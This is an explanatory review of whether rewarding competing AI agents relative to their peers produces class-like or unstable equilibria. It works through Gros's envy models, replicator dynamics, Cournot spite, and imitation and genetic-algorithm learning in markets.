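# Relative and absolute reward in the training of competing AI agents: does comparison with peers produce class-like and unstable equilibria?

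## Relative reward, absolute reward and the question about equilibria

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect more reward in future. When several agents learn in one environment, the designer must also decide whether to base each agent's reward on a comparison with its peers. Absolute reward depends only on the agent's own score. Rivals can still affect that score, for example by emptying a shared store before the agent reaches it, but the reward isn't calculated by comparing agents. Relative reward depends on how the agent's score compares with its peers' scores, measured as a difference, a ratio or a rank.

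Switching between absolute and relative reward can take only a very small change in software. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes MARLKIT, a toolkit for multi-agent reinforcement learning in which the reward rule can be replaced without changing the rest. By default, each agent receives its own raw reward. The ZeroSumReward option subtracts each agent's gain from the others' combined reward. The choice of reward rule affects what agents learn to do. Maisonhaute and colleagues ran one resource-collecting task under four reward rules, changing nothing else, and the agents' combined raw reward differed strongly between rules (ZeroSumReward was not one of the four). They also describe a 2017 experiment by Tampuu and colleagues with the video game Pong, in which agents with strictly opposed rewards learned to bounce angled shots off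 the walls, and rallies became shorter.

Researchers disagree about what relative reward does to a group of competing agents in the long run. Claudius Gros (2020), in *Self induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents*, predicts that identical agents split into an upper and a lower class once their rewards depend heavily enough on comparison with others. The models' term for the weight on comparison is "envy", which *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies* (2022) describes as the closest available notion. Other theorists expect mutual harm, or strategies that keep changing in response to one another without settling. Many engineers treat ranking as an ordinary training signal.

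Whether comparison with peers produces class-like and unstable equilibria depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that relative reward stratifies a population, dividing identical agents into groups with a gap between their rewards. The second is that relative reward destabilises the population. The third is that absolute reward does neither. A population can be stratified and stable if it splits into two classes and stays split. Gros found this in the 2020 model, where the class-divided state is an equilibrium that no agent gains by leaving. A population can also be unstable without being stratified, since agents whose strategies cycle forever may all earn the same on average. If absolute reward had the same faults, comparison with peers could not be their only cause.

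### Three practices that can pass for relative reward

The simplest relative reward is an agent's score minus its peers' scores, or its rank among them. ZeroSumReward is an example, and so is most training on games that one side wins and the other loses. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models on two-player games in which the two final rewards always sum to zero: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach with 26 new games written by a language model. Training on a larger model's play first raised a small model's average over 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and reinforcement learning on the games then raised it to 64.9. Games like these have no underlying absolute score, because one side's win is the other side's loss. The distinction between absolute and relative reward matters only where each agent has a score of its own,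 such as resources collected or a race time.

These systems learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, its own past versions, or a population of other learning agents. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) credits the method with surpassing human performance at chess, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an agent trains against a frozen opponent of identical design until its training converges, then replaces that opponent for the next round. Self-play determines the opponent but not how the reward is computed, so it works with absolute as well as relative reward.

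In rank-based selection, the trainer ranks whole agents and keeps, copies or discards them according to their rank. In population-based training, as *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes it, the trainer pauses at intervals to evaluate and rank every agent. The top quarter count as winners and the bottom quarter as losers, and copies of good performers replace bad ones. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses a population of eight, in which the worst fifth copy the weights of a member of the best fifth after every ten updates. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies population methods to language models and compares populations of 8 and 16. The agents in such a population need not interact, and each may learn from an entirely absolute reward, because comparison enters only when the trainer decides which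 agents' weights to keep.

Ranking also discards the size of an agent's lead. An agent that leads slightly and an agent that leads tenfold both come first, whereas selection in proportion to score would give the agent with the larger lead far more copies. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives equations for a population under proportional selection and says that similar equations can be written for ranks "at least formally", but leaves a rigorous convergence analysis of the ranked version to future work. A theorem about proportional selection therefore does not automatically apply to selection by rank.

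A trainer can also have one model attempt the same task several times and score each attempt against the others, as *ArenaRL* (2026) and *RRC* (2026) do. The same weights produce every attempt and receive every update, so no separate agent can fall behind. Success with such rankings is weak evidence about what happens when separate agents compete for rank.

### A crowding game with two agents

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines a game as a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. An agent plays a pure strategy if it always chooses the same action, and a mixed strategy if it chooses among several with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Some games have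 no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to some other, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third.

In Gros's game, each option i has a value v_i, and an agent that picks it loses κ, the crowding penalty, for each other agent that picks the same one. If m agents share the option, each earns v_i − κ(m − 1). Gros gives the example of friends shopping for a wine tasting at cellars that stock one bottle of each vintage, so the second friend to visit a cellar has to buy its second-best year.

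The simulations in that work use κ = 0.3. Keep that value and shrink the game to two agents, A and B, with one option worth 1.0 and another worth 0.9. Under absolute reward the payoffs are these, with A's first:

| | B picks the 1.0 option | B picks the 0.9 option |
|---|---|---|
| A picks the 1.0 option | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| A picks the 0.9 option | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Suppose A chooses the option with reward 1.0 and B the option with reward 0.9. A's reward would fall to 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it joined B, and B's would fall to 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it joined A. Neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The reverse arrangement, with B on the better option, is another. In this pattern, which Gros calls forced cooperation, the agents choose different options only because sharing one would lower their rewards.

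A and B differ only in where they happened to start, and neither reward contains any comparison, yet the two end up unequal. Crowding alone therefore produces some inequality. But two agents are too few to show stratification, because any two unequal rewards have a gap between them. A class structure needs several agents at or near one level, several at another, and none in between.

The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If A picks the 1.0 option two-thirds of the time, both options are worth 0.8 to B, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The agents then do equally well, but both are worse off than in either pure equilibrium because they collide five times in nine.

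### From equilibria to learning

Whether learning agents ever arrive at an equilibrium depends on how they learn. Gros's results rest on one particular rule, the replicator equation, which Gros ran in a version that advances in discrete steps. In continuous time it reads

dp_i/dt = p_i (u_i − ū)

where p_i is the probability that the agent picks option i, u_i is what that option pays given the others' current strategies, and ū is the agent's average payoff over its own options, weighted by how often it picks them. An option's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. That average belongs to the agent itself. Subtracting it is no comparison with peers, and an agent with absolute reward that learns this way still has absolute reward.

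When A always chooses the 1.0 option and B chooses evenly between its two options, B's rewards are 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8. The probability that B chooses the 0.9 option then grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.05. If B had been choosing that option only 1% of the time, the rate would be about 0.002. If B had never chosen it, the rate would be zero and would stay zero, however high the option's reward.

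The equation describes a special kind of learner. It moves in vanishingly small steps and responds to the true expected payoff of each option, with no noise from lucky or unlucky samples. It never tries an option it has dropped entirely, and it reacts to what the others are doing now without anticipating their replies. The equation comes from biology, but it also has a formal link to machine learning. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof by Börgers and Sarin that a simple trial-and-error rule follows the equation, over any fixed stretch of time, as the rule's steps shrink towards zero.

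Agents built on neural networks often learn by policy gradient instead. The training program uses sampled play to estimate which change in the network's parameters would raise expected reward, then makes a small change of that kind. It commonly subtracts a baseline from the reward, such as the reward the agent can expect from its present situation. Ding (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) lists several earlier works that connect policy gradient to the replicator equation, but *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that the simplest form of gradient ascent closely resembles that equation without quite reproducing it. Results that Gros derived under one rule therefore need a separate check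 under the other.

The word "unstable" has two meanings in this debate. In the first, an equilibrium is unstable if small disturbances grow. The mixed equilibrium of the crowding game is unstable in this sense under the replicator equation. Suppose A drifts up to picking the 1.0 option 70% of the time and B drifts down to 65%. B's expected reward is now 0.79 from that option and 0.81 from the other, so B picks it even less often. A's expected reward is 0.805 from that option and 0.795 from the other, so A picks it even more often. The gap widens until A almost always picks the 1.0 option and B almost always picks the other.

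Training is unstable if strategies keep moving or cycling instead of settling. By that standard, the crowding game just described is stable, since the agents leave one equilibrium and settle at another. Rock-paper-scissors is unstable. Garrido-Merchán ran the replicator equation on it from a starting mix of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the strategy circled the equilibrium without moving closer or farther away. (The product of the three probabilities, which is constant along such an orbit, was 0.0350 at the start and 0.034995 after fifty thousand steps.) The cycling is visible only in the strategies, because the reward stayed at zero throughout and a plot of it would have been flat, which is usually a sign that training has converged.

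Whether agents settle or cycle can depend on the learning rule, even when the game and the reward stay the same. With absolute reward, crowding games are congestion games, for which Garrido-Merchán guarantees that agents who take only improving steps eventually stop at an equilibrium in pure strategies. This guarantee assumes that agents move one at a time. If A and B both start on the 1.0 option and switch at the same moment to the 0.9 option, which would be the best reply if the other stayed, they collide there and earn 0.6 each. They then switch back together and repeat the cycle without end.

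## The view that comparison divides equal agents into classes

Crowding alone makes identical agents unequal, and Gros models what happens when those agents also compare themselves with one another. *Collective strategy condensation* (2021), the second of Gros's three papers on the subject, attributes the split into classes to three factors: options that differ in value, lower payoffs for agents that compete for the same option, and a reward that depends partly on how well an agent does relative to others.

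The agents in these papers are much simpler than a neural network. Each is a list of probabilities, one for every option, and it learns by revising the list. Because the agents are so simple, Gros can derive much of the result mathematically as well as simulate it.

### The payoff and the update rule

In the 2020 model, an agent that picks option i receives

E_i = v_i − κ · (sum of the other agents' probabilities of choosing i) + ε · p_i · log(R / R̄)

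The first term is the value of the option. Gros spaces the options evenly along a scale q from 0 to 2 and sets v = 1 − (1 − q)², so value is highest in the middle and falls toward both ends. The second term is the crowding penalty from the two-agent game, extended to agents that choose the option only some of the time. A rival that picks the option half the time adds a penalty of κ/2.

The third term is the comparison with peers. R is the agent's own average payoff, R̄ is the average of R over all agents, and ε, the envy weight, sets how much the comparison counts. The logarithm is positive if the agent's payoff is above the average, negative if it is below and zero if they are equal. Gros chose a logarithm because people perceive stimuli and numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale (the Weber–Fechner law). The model compares payoffs by their ratio and does not use ranks.

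The factor p_i, the agent's own probability of choosing option i, spreads the bonus or penalty over the options in proportion to how often the agent already chooses them. An agent above the average gets the largest bonus on its most frequent choice, which reinforces that choice. An agent below the average gets the largest penalty there, which pushes it towards other options. This is a modelling choice, and a different way of adding comparison to the reward might not have the same effect.

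To find where the agents end up, Gros gives them random starting probabilities and applies a stepwise form of the replicator equation:

p_i(next step) = p_i · (E_i + 20) / (sum over all options j of p_j · (E_j + 20))

The constant 20 keeps the numbers positive and the steps small. When payoffs are around 0.7, an option whose payoff is 0.1 above the agent's average becomes about half a percent more probable with each step. A typical run has 500,000 steps.

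### How comparison makes an agent spread its choices

The two-agent game shows how the process begins. In the equilibrium where A takes the 1.0 option and B takes the 0.9 option, suppose first that the comparison uses only these scores. The average is 0.95, and log(0.9/0.95) is about −0.054, so B's payoff from its usual option is 0.9 − 0.054ε. If B picked the 1.0 option instead, it would collide with A and get 0.7, but with no comparison penalty, because B's p_i is zero for an option it never picks. The two payoffs are equal when the weight ε is about 3.7, and above that B does better by sometimes joining A.

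B switches only partly. As its probability of picking the 0.9 option falls, so does the penalty attached to that option, and B stops where the two options give the same reward after the penalty. At ε = 5, this happens when B picks the 0.9 option about 10% of the time. The move reduces the comparison penalty but lowers A's actual score from 1.0 to 0.97 and B's from 0.9 to 0.88.

In the 2020 model, R already includes the comparison term, which creates a feedback loop. A's bonus raises the average, the higher average deepens B's penalty, and B's lower reward increases A's lead. Solving the equations with this loop included lowers the envy weight at onset from 3.7 to about 0.71, where A's reward is 1.16 and B's is 0.70. In the same game, reaching the onset therefore takes about five times as much envy weight when agents compare scores as when they compare total rewards. Designers who add a comparison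 term would have to choose between the two.

### How many mixed strategies become one

In a larger population, an agent below the average begins to mix in the same way, and each mixing agent at first uses its own small set of options. More agents mix as ε rises. In Gros's account, the strategies merge once no separate sets of options remain for new mixtures.

The payoff formula shows why overlapping strategies merge. The crowding on option i equals the total probability that all agents place on it, which can be called P_i, minus the agent's own share. Substituting this gives

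E_i = v_i − κP_i + p_i · [κ + ε · log(R / R̄)]

Every agent faces the same v_i and P_i, so only the last part can differ between agents. Suppose two agents with equal rewards both use option i, one slightly more often than the other. If the bracket is positive, the agent that uses i more earns more from it and increases its use further, while the other moves away from it. If the bracket is negative, their strategies converge.

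At ε = 0 the bracket is κ, which is positive, so agents always move apart and end on pure strategies. Comparison turns the bracket negative for any agent whose reward is below R̄ · e^(−κ/ε), which is 69% of the average when κ = 0.3 and ε = 0.8. Agents above this level keep separating from one another, and agents below it converge. Agents in the model cannot see or copy one another's strategies, so they converge only because they respond to the same crowding and the same average.

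### One hundred agents and one hundred options

Gros's main simulations use 100 agents, 100 options and κ = 0.3. The outcome depends on the envy weight as follows.

| Envy weight ε | Where the agents end up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 agents share 35 options in pairs, and 30 have an option to themselves |
| 0.4 | 56 agents in pairs, 34 alone, 10 on mixed strategies of their own |
| 0.65 | About half of 20 runs end as above, about half in two classes |
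| 0.8 | 20 agents on pure strategies, 80 on one shared mixed strategy |
| above about 2.2 | One agent on a pure strategy, occasionally two, and all the others on the shared one |

Without comparison, rewards are unequal but form a continuous range, from roughly 0.57 to 0.88 given the values and the penalty. Agents on the best options share them, which leaves each agent with at most 0.70. The highest reward goes to an agent just outside the shared region, whose option is not quite good enough to attract a second agent. This is forced cooperation on a larger scale, and it persists, with some mixing, up to an ε of about 0.6.

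Between about 0.6 and 0.75, the random starting probabilities determine which pattern appears. Above 0.75, every run ends in two classes. Each upper-class agent has one option and mostly avoids the others in its class, while all lower-class agents spread their choices over the same wide set of options, including those the upper class occupies. Only two levels of reward remain, one for each class. The starting probabilities alone determine which agents reach the upper class.

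The split does not depend on having 100 agents. Twenty agents with 20 options divide into 7 and 13 at ε = 0.7, and runs with 500 options differ only slightly from those with 100. A higher crowding penalty or more agents per option lowers the envy weight at which classes appear. In both cases, agents find it harder to avoid one another.

### What each class earns

Gros also derives the two rewards mathematically, for the case where no two upper-class agents share an option. Lower-class agents use many options, and all of these must pay them the same amount, R_L, or they would shift towards the better ones. Gros adds a second condition: an upper-class agent that visited one of the free options among them would also earn R_L there. The two conditions can hold together only if the bracket in the rewritten payoff is zero, which gives

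R_L = R̄ · e^(−κ/ε)

The second condition requires equality, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires only that the visit yield no more than the upper-class agent already receives. The replicator dynamics produce this equality while future upper-class agents still sometimes use those options, and Gros notes small deviations from it in the final state. The formulas therefore describe the outcome of this learning rule, and a different rule might reach a class-divided state with a different gap.

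The upper-class reward follows from a comparison on an occupied option. A lower-class visitor pays κ for colliding with the occupant. The occupant doesn't pay this, since it can't collide with itself, and it also collects the comparison bonus in full. Hence

R_U = R_L + κ + ε · log(R_U / R̄)

The value of the option has dropped out, so all upper-class agents earn the same, wherever they are. Lower-class agents visit the more valuable options more often, and the extra crowding cancels the extra value. Writing f_L for the lower class's share of the population, the two rewards are

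R_L = ε · (1 − f_L) / (e^(κ/ε) − 1) · log[(e^(κ/ε) − f_L) / (1 − f_L)]

R_U = ε · (1 − f_L · e^(−κ/ε)) / (1 − e^(−κ/ε)) · log[(e^(κ/ε) − f_L) / (1 − f_L)]

For the run with ε = 0.8, κ/ε is 0.375, e^0.375 is about 1.455 and f_L is 0.8. The logarithm is log(0.655/0.2), or about 1.186. The first formula gives R_L = 0.8 × 0.2/0.455 × 1.186, or about 0.42. In the second formula, e^(−0.375) is about 0.687, so R_U = 0.8 × 0.450/0.313 × 1.186, or about 1.37. The average over all 100 agents is 0.61, and the lower class earns 69% of it, as the first condition requires.

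The option values v_i do not appear in these formulas, so they affect the class rewards only through f_L, the size of the lower class. Gros tested this by replacing the curved value function with a triangular one, v = 1 − |1 − q|, and the formulas still held. Gros concludes that outside intervention can influence a class-divided society only indirectly. By analogy, if a designer of competing agents improved the poorer options, the gap between the classes would change only if the number of agents in each class changed.

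### Lower scores for every class

The reward gap of 0.95 is larger than the gap in what the agents achieve. Gros calls an agent's payoff without the comparison term its income, which corresponds to the agent's own score. In the last equation, the reward gap is the sum of κ, which is 0.30, and a comparison bonus of about 0.65. An upper-class agent has an income of about 0.72 and a lower-class agent about 0.42.

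That difference of 0.30 is no wider than the range of scores at ε = 0, which ran from 0.57 to 0.88. With comparison, no agents score in the middle of the range, the highest and lowest scores both fall, and the average drops from about 0.68 to about 0.48. Gros reports that envy did not raise the highest, lowest or average income in any of the simulations. Once classes have formed, the income of each stays nearly constant as ε grows, but the average keeps falling because fewer agents belong to the upper class.

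If all 100 agents played the same mixed strategy, they would collide constantly and each would earn about 0.42, the same as the lower class at ε = 0.8. Gros calls this arrangement communism, and the opposite extreme, with a single upper-class agent, monarchy. When Gros started simulations with every agent on the common strategy plus 1% random noise, the population always moved away from it. In the rewritten payoff, equal rewards make the logarithm zero and the bracket κ, so small differences between agents grow, whatever the envy weight.

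The class-divided state, by contrast, is stable. After a small disturbance, the replicator dynamics return the population to the same pattern. *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies* calls such states "local" Nash equilibria because the test covers only small changes. On this view, comparison destabilises equality and ordinary competition, but training still settles. The three papers' results show no endless cycling like that of rock-paper-scissors.

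### Comparing incomes instead of rewards

One of the referees in Royal Society Open Science's *Review History* (2020) liked the first model but encouraged Gros to try payoffs that were both more realistic and simpler. The 2022 version changes what agents compare. In the 2020 model an agent responds to other agents' total rewards, which include their own satisfaction or dissatisfaction with their standing. *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies* argues that agents could hardly estimate this, whereas incomes are visible. The reward becomes

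R_i = I_i + ε · p_i · log(I / Ī)

where I_i is the income from option i, I is the agent's average income and Ī is the average over all agents. The feedback loop from rewards to rewards is gone. Crowding also works differently, as it now removes a fraction of an option's value: I_i = v_i · (1 − κ · the sum of others' probabilities of choosing i), with κ = 0.5. Two agents on the same option therefore split its value equally, and a third gets nothing. The values run from 1 to 4.

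With 100 agents and ε = 1, incomes still form a continuous range. Half the agents have an option to themselves, 42 share in pairs, and 8 play separate mixed strategies that cover about three options each. With ε = 4 there are three classes. The counts, which Gros, in *Envy-induced collective strategy condensation*, a set of slides on the same model, lists by type of strategy, are:

- an upper class of 15 agents, each on an option that no other agent plays as a pure strategy
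- a middle class of 46 agents, sharing 23 options in pairs
- a lower class of 39 agents, all playing one mixed strategy over 62 options.

The middle class holds the most valuable options but gets only half their value, so some of its members earn more than the average and others earn less. All members of the lower class earn less than the average.

There are clear gaps between the classes' incomes, but no gap between the rewards of the lower and middle classes. The poorest middle-class agents earn less than the average and put all their probability on one option, so they receive the full comparison penalty. Lower-class agents earn even less, but they spread their choices so thinly that they receive almost no penalty, which offsets their lower incomes at the boundary between the classes. These two groups are therefore not separate classes if a class is defined by a gap in rewards, as in the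 2020 model, but they are if it is defined by a gap in scores.

The transition happens between ε of about 1.5 and 2.5. It is also less tidy than in 2020, since runs with 200 agents at ε = 4 end with an average of 2.9 mixed strategies, one large and the others small, all with very similar incomes. By ε = 6 there is typically only one mixed strategy.

Average income again falls once classes form, but average reward rises from 1.86 at ε = 0 to 2.11 at ε = 7. Anyone who monitored only the reward these agents train on would see a modest improvement and miss the fall in income.

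### Variations on the model

In the first variation, *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies* draws each agent's envy weight at random between 0 and 8, for an average of 4. Agents in the lower class then have nearly identical strategies instead of exactly identical ones. In a run with 400 agents, the lower class has 171 members. Their incomes all lie between 1.058 and 1.067, barely above the worst option's value of 1, while the average for the whole population is 1.525. The spread stays small because the comparison term has little effect on an agent that divides its choices among many options, whatever the agent's envy weight.

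Agents in that run were no longer identical. All members of the lower class had substantial envy weights, while agents with low weights were somewhat more likely to have incomes near the average. This fits the mechanism, in which a heavy envy weight gives a below-average agent more reason to leave its option.

The second variation replaces the crowding rule with one that splits an option's value among the agents choosing it. The value is divided by one plus the sum of the other agents' probabilities of choosing that option, so three agents on one option get a third each, and the payoff never falls to zero however many agents choose it. The classes still form, with only quantitative differences. This is evidence that they were not created by the harsh penalty in the earlier rule, under which a third agent on an option earned nothing.

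Gros also considers agents that compare themselves with each of the others instead of with the average. The paper shows that the two methods agree when incomes are close. Incomes are not close in the class-divided state, where the lower class earns about 30% less than the average, so this argument applies better to the beginning of the split than to its end. All of these variations keep the logarithm, the factor p_i and the replicator update.

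Genicot and Ray (2017), in *Aspirations and Inequality*, find a similar pattern in a separate economic model. In their model, people's aspirations depend on the incomes around them and determine how much they invest. When wealth is bounded, the population must end up unequal, typically in clusters. When growth can continue without limit, some starting conditions lead to equality. Social comparison can therefore produce clusters without Gros's payoff function, but it doesn't always do so.

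### How large envy is in people, and whether the model describes societies

In training, the designer chooses ε. For human societies, *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies* estimates it from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive share, but people often reject low ones.

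Gros applies the model's reward to the responder. If the sum is 1 and the responder's share is s, accepting gives s + ε · log(2s), since an equal share would be one half, and rejecting gives zero. A responder who is just willing to accept 0.4 has an ε of about 1.75. Option values in the 2022 model span a range of 3, so Gros multiplies by 3 and gets about 5.25, well inside the class-divided region. The paper calls this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

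The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 0.4. Gros takes it from Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, which reports that most proposers offer between 0.4 and 0.5 and almost none offer less than 0.2. These are offers, and a cautious proposer may offer more than the minimum a responder would accept. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from ultimatum experiments and likewise found that proposers offered 40% on average, with responders rejecting 16% of offers. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* gives a lower figure for the responders' own limit, reporting that they tend to reject offers below 30%. Putting 0.3 into Gros's formula gives an ε of only about 0.59, or 1.8 after the same scaling. This is near the start of the transition, where the model doesn't yet predict fully separated classes.

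Gros's conclusions about real societies have varied. The 2020 paper says it is unclear to what extent human societies follow the model, "if at all", and supposes that Western societies are probably still in the state of forced cooperation. The 2022 paper uses the ultimatum estimate to suggest that they may already be class-divided. It also acknowledges that real incomes show no clear gaps, which makes its definition of class better suited to models than to population data. In the statement from Goethe University, Gros goes further and says that the result makes striving for a communist society "seem unrealistic". That conclusion depends on the equal state being unstable, which the simulations support for agents of this kind but nobody has shown for people.

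## The view that relative reward makes agents harm their rivals

An agent can improve its standing by raising its own score or by lowering its peers' scores. A line of theory that began in evolutionary biology and entered economics in the 1980s focuses on the second route. It predicts that comparison leads agents to accept a loss in order to inflict a larger one on their rivals, a behavior known as spite. The agents end up equal, unlike those in Gros's models, but worse off than they would have been under absolute reward.

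### Two firms in one market

The usual illustration is the Cournot game, in which firms selling the same product simultaneously choose how much to make, and the price falls as their total output Q rises. With two firms, a price of 12 − Q and no costs, each firm's score is its profit, which is its output times the price.

Under absolute reward, each firm maximises its profit. If its rival produces 4 units, a firm that produces q earns q(8 − q), which is highest at q = 4. In the Nash equilibrium both therefore produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Each would earn 18 if both produced 3, but then either could gain by producing more.

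Now let each firm's reward be its profit minus its rival's. For firm 1 that is

(12 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂) = (12q₁ − q₁²) − (12q₂ − q₂²)

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is highest at q₁ = 6 whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore produce 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome, which is what firms would reach if they ignored their own effect on the price.

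Giving comparison less weight reduces its effect. If the reward is profit plus ε times the firm's lead over the average profit, each firm produces 6(2 + ε)/(3 + ε) units. At ε = 1, each firm produces 4.5 units and earns a profit of 13.5. At ε = 4, each produces about 5.1 units and earns about 8.8. Unlike Gros's models, this one has no threshold at which the firms split into richer and poorer.

Comparison can even steady such a market. Suppose three profit maximisers start at 2 units each and repeatedly make the best reply to one another's last outputs, all simultaneously. Their outputs alternate between 4 and 2 indefinitely. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, note that this way of adjusting was already known to be unstable with three or more firms. If the three firms instead maximise their lead over the average profit,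 their outputs run 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25 and converge on 4. With a fourth firm, however, the relative version cycles too. The three firms also earn less under relative reward, because they make no profit at 4 units each, whereas the cycling profit maximisers earn 12 each in every other round.

### Selection among a few competitors

The firms in this example try to beat each other because they are rewarded for it. Mark Schaffer showed that selection can produce the same behaviour in agents that have no such reward.

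Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy cannot spread. The standard definition assumes an infinite population whose members meet in pairs, so one newcomer has no noticeable effect on how everyone else fares. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the definition to small populations and larger contests. In these settings, a newcomer changes its rivals' scores as well as its own, and it spreads if it ends up ahead of them. A strategy is therefore stable if no newcomer can beat those who use it, even if a newcomer could raise its own score by switching to another strategy. Schaffer calls the resulting behaviour "spiteful" and finds that it grows stronger as the population shrinks.

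The duopoly shows how far this condition is from a Nash equilibrium. When both firms produce 6 and earn nothing, a firm that cuts its output to 3 raises the price to 3 and earns 9, the most it can earn while its rival produces 6. But the rival now earns 18. If survival depends on doing better than the rival, the firm that cut its output disappears, even though it raised its own profit.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this to challenge the economist Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation fairly summarises what a firm needs to survive. The conjecture fails if firms are large enough to move the price. A firm can then forgo profit, lowering its own chance of survival, and still be more likely to survive than competitors it has hurt more. Vallee and Yildizoglu explain that Schaffer also observed that a stable strategy in this sense is a Nash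 equilibrium of a different game, in which each player tries to beat the average. Selecting agents by relative performance can thus have the same effect as writing the comparison into their rewards.

In the Cournot game, the competitive outcome is the stable one for any number of firms, but comparison does less damage as firms are added. With the same demand and no costs, n profit maximisers arrive at a price of 12/(n + 1), which is 4 with two firms and 0.12 with a hundred. With many firms, ordinary competition therefore leaves almost no profit for spite to destroy.

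### Copying whoever earns most

Nobody needs to go out of business for this to happen. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, which *Econometrica* published in 1997, considers firms that tend to imitate successful behaviour and occasionally try something else. In the long run all of them produce the competitive output. The two-firm market shows the steps:

| Outputs | Price | Profits | What imitation does |
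|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | One firm tries 5 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 and 12 | The other copies it |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 and 10 | One firm tries 6 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 and 5 | The other copies it |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Any firm that cuts back earns less than its rival |

The firm that first tries 5 loses 1 by doing so, while its rival loses 4. An observer who sees only that round's profits would conclude that 5 is the better choice, but copying it makes both firms worse off.

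Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends the result to a wider family of games, including the use of common resources and contests in which players spend money to win a prize. But Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, prove that the result fails if firms' costs differ even slightly. Every outcome in which all firms choose the same output then recurs some fraction of the time. In their experiment with people, however, the competitive outcome still predicted the market well. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999), in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, cast doubt on imitation as the mechanism, because the players in their experiment were rather reluctant to imitate.

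Human reluctance matters little in population-based training, because the trainer does the copying. But the argument also holds only if agents can hurt one another. If each agent works on its own copy of a task, it can't raise its rank by lowering another's score, so selection by rank doesn't reward spite.

### The same algorithm with two kinds of comparison

*An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) isolated the effect of copying by running one learning method, a genetic algorithm, in two ways. The algorithm writes each possible output as a string of ones and zeros. More profitable strings are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The algorithm then splices pairs of parents together and occasionally flips a digit at random.

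In Vriend's social version, each firm's strategy is one string in a shared population, so the algorithm compares each firm's profit with its rivals' profits. In the individual version, each firm has its own population of strings. It plays one string per round, records the profit, and after a fixed number of rounds uses those records to breed a new set. Each string therefore competes only with the same firm's other strings. Social learning led to the competitive outcome and individual learning to the Cournot equilibrium, although the market and the algorithm's basic operations were the same. In the two-firm market above, each firm produces 6 units in the competitive outcome and 4 in the Cournot equilibrium.

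Later work supports the distinction but changes what it seems to depend on. *The separation of economic versus EA parameters in EA-learning* (Alkemade, La Poutré and Amman, 2004) models a market with four firms, a price of 256 − Q, where Q is total output, and a cost of 56 per unit. Each firm produces 40 and earns 1,600 in the Cournot equilibrium, and produces 50 and earns nothing in the competitive one. With a population of four strings, one per firm, the results depended on technical settings. With seven-digit strings, the average output was close to 50, but individual runs varied widely, and in some the firms ended up producing so much that they lost money. When the four firms drew their strategies from a shared pool of about 100, learning was still social, but output approached 40 in every run.

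Alkemade and colleagues blame the small population's lack of variety, which stops the search too early. Schaffer's theory suggests a further reason. In a pool of 100, a string that overproduces hurts only the three strings that play in the same round, and the other 96 escape. Applying Schaffer's condition to this market gives a stable output of

q = 200 / (5 − 3/(N − 1))

where N is the number of strings in the pool. That is exactly 50 for N = 4 and about 40.2 for N = 100, close to what the simulations produced in the large pool. What matters on this account is how many of the agents under comparison are in a position to harm one another. A trainer who ranks eight agents that all share one environment creates a much stronger incentive for spite than one who ranks a hundred agents that meet in groups of four.

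Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos (2009) obtained nearly the reverse of Vriend's result in *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games*, and the same dilution may explain why. They gave each of 4 or 20 firms between 20 and 50 strings. The firms' strategies reached the Nash equilibrium when all firms' strings were pooled before breeding the next generation, but not when each firm bred only from its own. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Protopapas and colleagues accept that Vriend's individual version brings the market's total output and price to their Cournot values, but they find that the separate firms' outputs do not settle at their Cournot values.

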